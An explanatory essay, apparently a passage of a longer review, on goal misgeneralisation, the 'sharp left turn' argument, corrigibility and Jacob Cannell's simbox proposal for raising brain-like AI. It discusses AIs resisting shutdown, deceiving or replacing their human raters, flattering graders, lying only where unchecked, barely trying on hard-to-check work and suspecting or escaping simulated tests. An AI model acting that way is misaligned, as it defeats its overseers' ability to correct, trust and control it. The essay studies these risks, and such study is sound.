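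Continued reward eventually corrected the agent's behaviour, but only after the damage was done. The agent first learned to leave the trees alone when only one to three remained, and the forest began to grow back. By the end it cut freely only when there were seven or more trees, and most worlds had between six and nine standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent destroyed the forest and never recovered, because with no trees left it had nothing to learn from.

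This is the best early evidence that an agent can unlearn a bad goal from experience. The unlearning depended on a reward that measured the right thing throughout and an environment that let the agent recover from its mistake. It is also debatable whether the goal changed. The agent earned points for trees the whole time, and it might have failed to learn how trees grow back, which would be a gap in its skill. Shah and colleagues call it a wrong goal because the behaviour fits "cut as fast as possible", but an agent with the right goal that expected the trees to regrow would have behaved the same way.

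### Why the reward could not choose between the goals

Shah and colleagues explain the mechanism with an example that needs no neural network. Alice wants a program to book flights the way she would. It scores each flight by adding up weights for price, stops and flying at night, and searches for weights that reproduce her past choices. Twice, she chose a non-stop night flight over a one-stop night flight and a one-stop day flight. Their prices were 7, 4 and 8, respectively, the first time and 8, 5 and 7 the second.

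Alice's true weights are −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night. On the first occasion, they give her choice a score of −10, against −12 and −13 for the alternatives. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 also reproduce both of her choices, giving the first a score of 9, against 1 and 3 for the alternatives. A program with these weights prefers expensive night flights. Given a non-stop day flight priced at 4 and a non-stop night flight priced at 9, it books the night flight, which she would hate. Her choices were correct data, but they never included a case where only price or the time of day differed.

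The same thing happens when a network learns from reward and two goals earn the same amount throughout training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states a general lemma that training that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, worked out what training does with such a tie in a simple model. Suppose that an agent is a mixture of fixed policies, and that policy $i$ is in control with probability $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. Training adjusts the numbers $\eta_i$ to raise the expected reward. If policy $i$ earns $r_i$ on average and the whole mixture earns $\bar{r}$, then

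$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where the dot means the rate of change. Policies that earn less than the maximum die out. Now take two policies that both earn the maximum, $r^*$, one that seeks to help and one that seeks smiles. The gap between them changes at the rate

$$\dot{\eta}_1 - \dot{\eta}_2 = (w_1 - w_2)(r^* - \bar{r})$$

This is positive if policy 1 is more likely and some worse policy is still lowering the average reward. Training therefore increases the lead of whichever policy was already more likely, even though both earn the same reward.

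Which goal an agent tends to learn depends on the agent and its earlier training. Langosco and colleagues' mouse followed colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, and found that the agents usually valued shape more than colour. They trained 96 of the 108 agents twice, first on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first round persisted through the second, even when the new target lacked the old feature. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. This is discouraging for a company that hopes to retrain a robot after delivery, because goals learned in the simulator could influence what the robot learns next.

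### Prevention through varied training levels

The obvious remedy is to train agents in situations where the two goals require different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced goal failures, and that doing so in more levels reduced them further. When Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, their agent learned to collect it anywhere in a level.

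Domain randomisation, which roboticists use to make skills transfer, helps the intended goal transfer only if it happens to vary what distinguishes that goal from others that fit the training. CoinRun's 100,000 generated levels varied a great deal, but in the original training the coin was always at the end.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested how rare the informative levels can be. They built one maze with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. With ordinary random sampling, the agents learned the wrong goal unless informative levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

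Rare informative levels may not be enough, because a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still score almost perfectly in training. Suppose that the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1. The policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on an informative one, so if informative levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, its average loss is at most $\alpha$. With one informative level in 200, that is at most 0.005, and training that stops within 0.005 of the best possible score may well produce a policy that pursues the proxy. If nearly every level after the move is informative, the same policy can do very badly.

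Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against the worst case instead of the average. They use regret, the difference between the best possible result in a level $\theta$ and the result that the agent's policy $\pi$ gets there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent has high regret and gives it those levels more often. If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary gives it more mazes with cheese outside the corner. In theory this solves the problem, because an agent whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, however rare they were in training.

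Regret-based training helped a lot in practice but did not always work. All the regret-based methods learned the intended goal in the corner maze when 1% of levels were informative. The best one still worked in all three mazes at the lowest positive share tested, one level in 100,000. However, it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible result, which designers don't have for most real tasks. When the same method had to estimate the best possible result from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary random sampling on keys and chests. If training contains no informative levels, the adversary cannot select any unless it can create them.

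The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. For the household robot, the designers would have to simulate a grieving family and specify a reward that distinguished comforting them from making them smile. If the designers could anticipate that case, they would already have solved much of the problem.

Other methods do some of the correction after the agent moves to a new environment. The agent in *CoinRun* kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without reward information, and pursued the coin correctly. Trinh and colleagues let their agent ask a supervisor for help, which consistently improved its results. But when the agent decided whether to ask by checking its own internal state, it asked only after it had already made mistakes, perhaps because an agent confidently pursuing the wrong goal doesn't detect anything unusual.

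### From games to robots and language models

All the agents in the 2021 and 2022 experiments were tested in simulation, and the graphics, controls and physics of their games usually stayed the same. The experimenters mostly changed only the feature that distinguished the two goals. The agents had little need to adapt their skills, so it is not surprising that the skills held up better than the goals. A fair comparison would test a skill and a goal under the same shift, which neither these experiments nor the earlier ones with robots did.

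These examples also don't show how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of them to produce it. They would like someone to estimate how often agents pursue a wrong goal when a feature that stayed constant in training changes. The agent that followed a bad guide is more informative because nobody designed it to fail, but it is only one case.

Large robot datasets offer some evidence about unplanned confounds. Many recent robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined a collection of more than a million such recordings. It combines smaller datasets with different rooms, cameras and tasks, so the background often indicates the task. In a simulator, the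 researchers told three models trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

Instructions can be almost redundant in this kind of training. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model that never received instructions succeeded at 44.6% of simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that did.

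Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested the problem on a physical two-armed robot. In the demonstrations, a purple cup with a blue towel behind it always went to the left, and a green cup on a plain table always went to the right. They then swapped the instructions. One model succeeded in every trial with the familiar pairings but in none with the swapped ones, where it always used the arm that matched the cup and background. A second model, trained on the same 200 demonstrations, followed the visual cue in 27.5% of swapped trials and the instruction in 47.5%, so the models' own biases made a large difference. A training method that made the visual cue less dependable raised the models' success on swapped trials to 100% and 92.5%. Each result comes from a single training run.

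These robots kept a physical skill and used it for the wrong task, which is closer to the household example than anything in CoinRun. But training and use both took place on the same real robot, so no transfer from simulation was involved. The robots also may not have learned a goal at all. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a simulated robot seemed to be replaying a movement. It carried out its usual task when the instruction was gibberish, and it grasped at the air when experimenters removed the object it was supposed to pick up.

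Language models can show the same pattern even though they have no body. Shah and colleagues gave a model ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then calculated the sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it tended to ask what 6 was before answering.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built a more extreme case. They taught a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Rewarding correct answers to A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero. The questions were the same apart from the label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer B questions. It refused them because training had selected the Alice character.

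They also built a version in which the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's work on those tasks, but it still did badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those but not on the 2027 tasks. The researchers put this behaviour in by hand, and it may never arise naturally, but here an agent kept learning from correct rewards and still got each new year's tasks wrong.

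## The 2022 argument that reality corrects beliefs but not values

Researchers had designed most of the 2021 and 2022 games so that an agent could keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, which left it unclear whether the same would happen elsewhere. In June 2022, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave a general reason to expect that it would.

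In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that "reality hits back" when an agent has a wrong belief. The belief leads to wrong predictions, and training repairs whatever produced them. Training doesn't similarly correct a goal that fits the training cases but fails on a wider range. There is roughly one right answer about what the world is like, so learning pushes every agent towards it. But there are endless possible goals, and many are stable, meaning that an agent with one would choose to keep it on reflection. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment once capabilities start to generalise far.

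Soares makes the same claim using the metaphor of a well. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so agents with different histories converge on similar ways of thinking, as if sliding into the same well. But the well has a "free parameter", the agent's goal, and no second well draws that goal towards what the designers want.

In Soares's example, a fictional company called OpenMind trains AIs in video games and other simulated environments. The AIs learn to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one AI's abilities suddenly grow far beyond what they were in training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". The AI still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely,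 as it was trained to, because that mistake would hinder almost any aim. But being shut down would also hinder almost any aim, so its training to accept shutdown stops working.

### Simple methods and complicated goals

Supporters of the claim give several reasons for it besides the quality of the feedback. One is that competence has a shorter description than alignment. Yudkowsky thinks a relatively simple structure explains why complicated thinking machines work, and that alignment has no equally simple core for training to find.

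A modest difference in complexity could matter a great deal when the training data don't distinguish the goals. Suppose a learning method is biased toward simple goals, and gives a goal whose shortest description takes $\ell$ bits a starting weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$. If "make people smile" takes 20 bits and "help people" takes 50, the odds start at $2^{30}$ to 1, about a billion to one, in favour of smiles. The data would have to supply 30 bits of evidence to even the odds, but in the simulated home, where both goals earn the same reward, they supply none. These numbers are invented, and real networks follow no such exact rule.

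This reason is weaker than it looks, because a skilled helper also needs thousands of facts that have no short description, such as which drawer the corkscrew is in. The method for acquiring skills may be simple, but the facts still have to come from experience. The argument therefore holds only if the helper learns facts from experience better than it learns goals.

Another reason is Soares's point that the goal is a free parameter. Practice at cooking, chess and carpentry would all improve an agent's planning, whatever it was planning for, but these tasks have no common goal to teach. More generally, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing cannot provide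 adequate assurance of safety for widely used general AI systems. This supports the idea that training data underdetermines goals, but it applies to skills as well, since a network can also learn a shortcut for recognising cups. The difference between skills and goals therefore has to come from what happens after training.

### What an observation can change

The corrective-feedback argument is easiest to state for an agent that plans. Let $\phi$ be the adjustable numbers in the helper's world model and $\psi$ those in its scoring component. Given everything that has happened so far, $h_t$, the helper chooses the action with the best expected score:

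$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_o P_\phi(o \mid h_t, a)\,U_\psi(o)$$

Here $P_\phi$ is the probability that the world model gives to an outcome $o$, and $U_\psi$ is the score of that outcome. The helper then acts and observes what really happens, $o_t$. The world model's error is

$$L_t(\phi) = -\log P_\phi(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

which is large when the helper thought the actual outcome unlikely. Learning changes $\phi$ to reduce this error. The goal numbers $\psi$ do not appear in the formula, so the observation gives no reason to move them in any direction. Changing them requires a further number, $r_t$, that labels the outcome as good or bad. The helper could then reduce an error such as $(r_t - U_\psi(o_t))^2$, but somebody, or some built-in mechanism, has to provide the label.

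The helper could get far more feedback on its predictions than on its conduct. If it makes ten observations a second for twelve hours, it can check 432,000 predictions in a day, while a talkative family might comment on its conduct five times.

Now suppose the helper arrives in the real flat and weighs two hypotheses about the kitchen floor. If the floor is slippery, the helper slips on any given step with probability 0.8. If the floor is ordinary, the probability is 0.1. The helper begins with even odds and slips on its first two steps. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities each time:

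$$\frac{P(\text{slippery} \mid \text{two slips})}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid \text{two slips})} = 1 \times \left(\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)^2 = 64$$

Two slips have moved the odds to 64 to 1. Even a badly mistaken starting belief would not last long. If the simulated home had been carpeted throughout, the helper might start at 1,000 to 1 against a slippery floor, but four slips in a row would still move the odds to about 4 to 1 in favour. After ten steps with eight slips, a typical result on a slippery floor, the evidence favours a slippery floor by more than 800,000 to 1.

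The same slips contain no information about whether the helper should be pursuing help or smiles. The floor is equally slippery whichever goal the designers intended, so

$$\frac{P(\text{two slips} \mid \text{help is the right goal})}{P(\text{two slips} \mid \text{smiles are the right goal})} = 1$$

and the odds between the goals stay where they were. A thousand more slips would not change them. And this calculation is generous, because it treats the right goal as something the helper wonders about. An agent that simply pursues smiles has no such question in its world model.

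Reality's correction of beliefs also has limits. Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, and the helper only learns about places it goes. If it seeks smiles and spends all day in the living room, it may never discover that the back step is icy. Its goal therefore affects which of its skills get corrected. If the argument is right, an agent should improve rapidly at the skills it uses for its own purposes, which may not be the ones its owners care about.

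### The 2026 version, in which the agent corrects itself

In Yudkowsky's account, the training process makes the correction by adjusting the network. The fuller argument in the Goodfire essay, which Lucius Bushnaq published on 19 August 2026, adds a correction from the agent's own reasoning. This second correction can work even if the network never changes again.

Bushnaq imagines a model that has learned to calculate logarithms but has also picked up a false rule from its training data, that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. When the model applies the rule in use, it gets a wrong answer that contradicts other information it has, stops dependent code from running, or makes a simulated suspension bridge behave badly in a storm. The model traces the mistake to the logarithm and recalculates it without using the rule. It does this without supervision,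 because its goal of making the bridge calculation work is enough to lead it to correct the error.

Suppose training was meant to make a model value niceness, but flattering the raters sometimes earned a better score. The model ends up valuing both things that seem nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices this second desire, it may well form an opinion about it, but it will judge the desire by its other current desires. It could decide to drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or blend the two into a new trait. Bushnaq describes this as self-correction towards "a fixed point of its current goals", with no outside standard to correct those goals as a failing bridge corrects false beliefs. People similarly work around an ill-timed rush of adrenaline in an exam but don't try to make their desires serve natural selection better.

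Bushnaq also explains why training reliably produces skill even though its designers understand it poorly. Real training environments contain wrong labels, bugs and strategies that nobody anticipated. The training loss measures how badly a model is doing, and general competence helps to reduce it on almost any task, including tasks the designers set by accident. If they mean to train a model on weather records but load Spanish Wikipedia instead, the model will still learn something. Even a model that cheats a good verification system has to become cleverer to do it.

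Accidents do not help alignment in this way, and alignment can even raise the loss. Bushnaq's example is a model with something like human empathy that has to solve ten million calculus problems. It might spend some of its effort considering whether this is the best thing to be doing, and would then score slightly worse than a model with a stranger, more single-minded goal. A model that sincerely held the values its trainers wrote down would also pass up some opportunities to please the graders. Training would then select against the intended goal even within the training environment, before any transfer. This is a more serious problem than the one about smiles and help, where the two goals scored equally well.

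The logarithm example probably applies less well outside subjects like mathematics and programming, where mistakes soon show. An agent can only correct an error if it can see that the error is hindering it. If the helper cooks slightly too salty food for a family too polite to mention it, the error in its cooking may last as long as the error in its goal.

### Whether human feedback can correct goals

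One objection is that goals do receive feedback. Developers train models on human preferences, and this data corrects bad behaviour just as observations correct bad predictions. Developers might constrain even very capable systems if they had enough varied examples and used AI to help produce them.

The reply is that the training signal pushes back, and the signal is not the same thing as what people want. Yudkowsky stresses that human raters make regular, predictable errors. Suppose the family rates the helper out of ten, and that after a bereavement they would really be better off with quiet help than with jokes, but out of politeness they rate jokes one point too high. If single ratings vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent ratings is

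$$\bar{r} = \text{true value} + \text{bias} + \text{random error of about } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 2$, a hundred ratings reduce the random error to 0.2 and ten thousand reduce it to 0.02, but the bias remains one point. More data of the same kind therefore trains the helper more precisely to please polite people.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) may provide a current example. It describes models that aim for apparent success and barely seem to try on writing and conceptual tasks, where work is very hard to check. Training environments that reward the appearance of success could produce the first habit, though the second probably has partly separate causes. These are one user's impressions, including of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, not a controlled measurement.

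Critics of the argument rightly reply that a reward need not perfectly state what people want, because it is a tool for shaping the agent. If a trainer penalises a model whenever it is caught lying, the model may become honest, even though "avoid penalties for lying" would be a terrible goal for it to maximise. But the model might instead learn to lie only where nobody checks. The penalties alone do not determine which of these it learns, so the designers still need to know what their feedback has produced.

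*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes making the feedback more informative by training on more types of decision, such as whether to evade human control, and in more contexts. It also warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. This is a particular problem for simulations, since a capable agent may work out that an emergency is staged.

Other proposals use AI to help the raters, for instance by having two systems debate an answer in front of a human judge. Sceptics reply that this works only if helping the judge is easier than fooling the judge in nearly every case, because a system that gains from deception will look for the exceptions. Still, people's judgements are more reliable on some questions than on others. People contradict themselves about borderline cases, but they would consistently object to being killed. Human feedback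 may therefore be good enough to rule out the worst goals, even if it can't pick out the best one.

### A cheap pointer, and a goal that lasts

Aligning an agent might also take very little information. A model needs vast amounts of data to learn about the world, but once it has a concept of helping people, training might only have to point its goals at that concept. There was some evidence for this from language models by 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to adapt to summarising text. Millidge later built a broader case on similar observations.

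This answers the argument from description length quite well. "Help people" may take 50 bits to describe from scratch but only a few for an agent whose world model already contains the idea. However, "make people smile" would also take only a few bits, so a short pointer can still pick out the wrong goal. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to aim a pointer at events in the world rather than at sensor readings and the reward signal. A camera can show a smiling household in many situations where the household is not well.

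If the designers do get the goal right, the lack of correction helps them. Thane Ruthenis (2022), in *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, argues that a sufficiently safe goal, once in place, should persist through a leap in ability because the agent would protect it, even though methods that depend on continuing human feedback would break down. This seems to follow from the same premises that Yudkowsky and Soares use. If reality doesn't change values for better or worse, the outcome depends on what the agent valued when it left training.

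Ruthenis lists three unsolved problems: specifying such a goal, getting it into the agent, and what the essay calls goal translation. The last is especially relevant to transfer, because an agent with a goal defined in one environment has to work out what that goal means in another. The simulated home had one resident, but the real flat may have a couple who disagree about the heating, a toddler who wants the scissors, and a dog. Even a helper with exactly the intended goal in the simulator has to extend it to cases the simulator never included, and nothing in the flat automatically shows which extension is right.

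### An agent that wants correction

Perhaps the designers could avoid fixing the goal in advance by building a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction from the people responsible for it. A comment on Ruthenis's essay describes such an agent as one that looks to its environment for the data that define its goal. The designers would then have to instil only the aim of finding out what these people want and doing it.

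For such an agent, a mistake about values becomes a mistake about the world, and observations can correct it. Suppose the helper is unsure whether the family wants help or smiles, and starts with even odds. It thinks the chance of a complaint after a joke is 0.9 if they want help and 0.2 if they want smiles. Two complaints then give

$$1 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 20$$

so the odds are about 20 to 1 that they want help. The helper has learned about its goal in the same way that it learned about the floor.

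This is the most promising reply to the corrective-feedback argument, but it depends on two things that observation does not guarantee. First, the helper must want to do what the family wants. A smile-seeker could make the same inference and use it only to choose better jokes. Bushnaq makes this point about a desire to have the values one's trainers intended, which the trainers must first put into the agent cleanly enough for it to dominate the agent's other desires. Second, the helper must interpret people correctly. If it learned in simulation that people have what they want whenever they smile, it could predict every complaint accurately and still be wrong about what the family wants.

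Yudkowsky thinks that corrigibility also conflicts with competence. An agent that is switched off can't achieve its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. Yudkowsky compares training a capable agent to accept correction to training an arithmetic system to say that 222 + 222 is 555. The system may learn the exception, but the exception is likely to fail on new problems. The comparison fits an agent that is sure of its goal, but an unsure agent has some reason to accept correction, since the people correcting it may know something it doesn't. That reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident.

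### Leaving a simulation without a leap in ability

People can keep giving feedback after an AI moves from simulation to reality. Yudkowsky answers that a capable agent can also get good feedback by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give it, and that some mistakes leave nobody to give feedback. This reply is strong for an AI that could overpower its operators, but much weaker for a household robot. The robot might hide a broken cup, but it could hardly stop its manufacturer from recalling it.

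Yudkowsky and Soares were mainly concerned with an AI that suddenly masters fields like bioengineering. Some of their premises, but not all, clearly apply to an agent that merely leaves a simulator. Yudkowsky argues that developers must train an AI where its failures are harmless and attempts are easy to repeat, then rely on its alignment somewhere else. Harmless failures and easy repetition are also the usual reasons for using a simulator. Experience in a new kitchen likewise corrects a robot's wrong predictions without determining its goal, and the people there give imperfect feedback, however capable the robot is.

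In a follow-up essay in July 2022, Soares separated the claim that alignment generalises less well from the claim that the leap is likely to break alignment properties an AI already has. The corrective-feedback argument supports only the first claim. A review posted beneath *A central AI alignment problem* suggests a further mechanism that could support the second. A network in training may begin as a loose collection of habits that together roughly pursue some goal. Further training then favours a more coherent agent because it performs better, but that agent need not have the same goal as the habits it replaces. This change of goal could happen to a helper that keeps training in the real world, but moving the helper out of the simulator would not cause it.

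The prediction that safeguards will fail together, too quickly for people to respond, also depends on a sudden jump in abilities. In a discussion of Byrnes's review of the debate, one participant expects abilities to grow fairly smoothly, so that developers can learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing from the training data. Another objects that the absence of a sharp left turn so far is a poor reason to expect there will never be one. For household robots, the first participant has the stronger argument, because a company could deliver ten robots and watch what they did before delivering ten thousand.

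Yudkowsky warns that greater intelligence gives an AI options it never had before, and moving from simulation to reality can still do the same for an agent whose intelligence has not changed. In the simulated home, the helper could not unplug its own camera, read the company's complaint log or order biscuits online. Its training contains no evidence about how its goal would lead it to use these options, and its skills will be improving every day as it discovers them.

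For a brain-like agent, the premise that matters most is that nothing in the real world labels outcomes as good or bad. That premise would not hold, because the agent's innate reward would keep labeling them. The equations would then keep receiving $r_t$, and the agent's goals could keep changing, for better or worse, depending on what the programmers had chosen to reward.

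## The 2022 proposal to raise brain-like AI in simulated worlds

The programmers of a brain-like agent have to choose an innate reward that leads to good values and find out whether it works before the agent can do much harm. Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes doing both in simulation. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a simulation sandbox, a closed virtual world in which developers raise and test agents.

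### An upbringing without computers

Agents in a simbox would begin with almost no knowledge and learn by living among other agents, cooperating and competing with them to survive. Cannell suggests starting with a text adventure run by a language model, moving on to something like Minecraft, and ending with detailed fantasy worlds. All of these worlds would be low-technology, because an agent that has never come across the idea of a computer is unlikely to suspect that it lives in one. It would also lack the knowledge to escape, however intelligent it was, just as Einstein would probably have become a farmer, or at best a philosopher like Plato, if he had grown up in a village around 400 BCE.

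Human judges would score how altruistically each agent behaves when its choices matter to others, and could inspect its thoughts and memories. The agents would never know about the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point about human raters and their predictable errors. But developers would still use the scores to choose between designs, which selects for whatever impresses the judges. Keeping the best of a thousand designs applies about ten bits of selection pressure ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$), far less than training on the scores would.

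Cannell worries more that religion would spoil the test than that agents would hack their way out of the simulation. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness has a selfish reason to be kind, so the world's designers would have to write belief systems without that kind of divine judgement.

The most promising agents would face a final test in which one agent wins overwhelming magical power. It can then give up its own life to resurrect all the other agents and empower them permanently, or it can keep the power forever while they stay dead. The developers could also copy the losing agents out of several parallel worlds and ask which winner's world they would prefer to be resurrected in.

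### Finding a learned concept with a crude detector

Cannell thinks an agent can easily learn what others value. An agent that lives with others has to predict their reactions, so its world model will come to include their goals. The hard part is making the agent care. Programmers can't write an innate reward that refers to the agent's concept of other people's welfare, because that concept doesn't exist at the start and could later form anywhere among billions of connections.

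Cannell's best guess is that brains solve this by "correlation-guided proxy matching". A built-in circuit recognises something crudely, while the learning system gradually forms a better representation of the same thing. The two tend to be active at the same time, and the circuit can use this correlation to find and connect to the learned representation. The agent's motivation then follows that representation as it improves. For example, babies are born with a face detector that responds to little more than a smiley-face pattern, but this is enough to locate the far better face recognition they learn later.

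Cannell describes the rule only in words, but a minimal version is easy to write down. Let $d$ be the detector's activity over some early period and $z_i$ the activity of learned representation $i$. The rule picks

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \operatorname{corr}(d, z_i)$$

and the agent's planner then scores predicted outcomes by $z_{i^*}$.

This rule can easily connect the robot's motivation to the wrong concept. Suppose the household robot has a built-in smile detector that is right 90% of the time. People in its simulated world smile 80% of the time when they are doing well and 20% of the time when they are doing badly. The robot has learned separate representations of "this person is smiling" and "this person is doing well". The detector agrees with the smile representation 90% of the time, but with the welfare representation only $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of the time. The rule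 therefore connects the robot's motivation to smiles, even though it has a good concept of welfare.

Cannell proposes a remedy that was unavailable to evolution. Developers could raise some agents first, use network-inspection tools to find the circuits that represent other agents' welfare, and build a pruned copy into the next agents as their detector. If the copied circuit is right about welfare 85% of the time, it matches the welfare representation that often but the smile representation only 71% of the time, so the matching rule selects welfare. This works only if the researchers identify the right circuit and it still functions on real people. Cannell accepts that matching fails when early experience differs too much from the conditions the built-in circuit is suited to, as when a young animal imprints on the wrong thing.

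In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes says proxy matching is very much on the right track, but he expects human social instincts to include about thirty separate innate reactions, while Cannell may expect about five. Byrnes also doubts that a correct match would be enough. In a comment on Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he points out that someone distressed by another person's helplessness can relieve the distress by helping, by not thinking about that person, or by deciding that the person doesn't count.

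The agent also needs some motivation before its concept of welfare has formed. Cannell would start it with curiosity and a drive to increase its own power, then shift control to altruism by adulthood. If the shift comes too early, the agent may not learn enough about others to help them, but if it comes too late, the agent could become powerful and selfish. Cannell regards this balance as the central difficulty of the approach.

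### Other people's options as a goal

The "E" in LOVE offers an alternative to learning what people value in detail. Empowerment is roughly the range of things that an agent could bring about in future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined it as the information capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Cannell prefers to measure the effect on the state of the world, since an agent could score well on the original definition by standing in front of a mirror. For an agent in state $s$ that takes $n$ actions, this version is

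$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(a_1,\dots,a_n;\, s_n \mid s)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the actions reveal about the resulting state $s_n$. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions.

If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Someone with a broken wheelchair might be able to reach 4 states by the evening, which is 2 bits of empowerment. With a working wheelchair, they might be able to reach 32, which is 5 bits. A robot that maximises this person's empowerment therefore has a reason to mend the wheelchair, even if it doesn't know where the person wants to go.

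Cannell argues that the goal of empowering people would hold up better than specific values because health, knowledge, money and influence help with almost any long-term aim. An AI could therefore make mistakes about what people want and still give them what they need to get it. Cannell also argues that the specific values that differ most from empowerment are the most likely to change over time, so fixing them in an AI could be disastrous.

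The goal of giving people more options is attractive for transfer because its formula is the same in simulation and reality. Only the details change, so more options might mean a sharp axe in a fantasy village and a bus pass in a real town. However, the robot would have as little reason to sit quietly with a grieving family as to tell them a joke, because neither gives them new options.

Cannell describes some experimental support from Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques. In a simple grid world, their assistant opened a door for another agent and got out of its way, which let that agent reach a reward the assistant knew nothing about. But when the assistant planned only a short way ahead, it tried to help by blocking the other agent's path, to keep that agent out of a tunnel where it would have fewer options. Evidently, a slightly wrong estimate of someone's options can make an assistant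 obstructive.

Byrnes objects that people want power in order to use it. An AI that always wants people to have more options later would never want them to use any now, and might prefer to change them so that they no longer wished to. For example, it might remove people's feelings of trust and friendship and replace those bonds with a system of contracts that coordinates people better. Cannell replies that developers could set a date for the AI to maximise people's empowerment. If the date were 2048, the AI would not care how people used their power in 2049. He would also have the AI learn people's short-term wishes directly and be conservative about changing them. These repairs are reasonable, but they bring back some of the specific values that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

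A recent theorem may add to this objection. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports David Abel's proof that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity, roughly how much its experience shapes what it does. If this applies to people, an AI that maximised someone's empowerment would make that person harder to influence or teach.

### Moving a mind, a recipe or a score

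Cannell expects most agents to be born and to die in the simulation. For many agents, the risk would limit what leaves to a few bits of test results or nothing at all. An entire agent would leave only if its benefits clearly outweighed the danger. He later explained in a discussion that the main plan does not require moving memories or trained models into reality. Developers would perfect an agent's design and upbringing in the simulation, then use both to train a new agent on real experience.

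If developers do move a trained mind into the real world, it brings both its skills and its goals, so the earlier arguments about transfer apply in full. Its ability to plan and read other people might carry over. Its knowledge of spells would be useless, but experience would soon correct it. Its concern for others would extend to real people only if it recognised them as the kind of thing it cared about. It would also discover that its mind is a physical process running on a computer, although minds in its old world were separate from matter. Cannell thinks an AI powerful enough to be worrying could probably adjust its beliefs to this. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle how the AI's goals would apply to the world as it now understands it.

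An agent trained by rerunning the recipe in reality learns both its skills and its goals from real experience, so neither has to transfer from simulation. Its skills face no reality gap because it never practised in a simulator. Its goals form around real people, so it doesn't have to extend a concern for simulated villagers to humans. However, the recipe's tendency to produce altruism still has to transfer. Byrnes warns that the same training procedure could produce aligned agents in simboxes and misaligned ones in reality, because the two differ in so many ways.

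Cannell answers that humans born in the year 0 and in 2000 grew up in very different worlds, yet this seems to have made little difference to their alignment. This is good evidence that an upbringing can still work when technology changes. But children in both periods grew up with real human parents, whose faces and voices human instincts had evolved to recognise, whereas developers would have tuned the recipe's instincts on simulated people.

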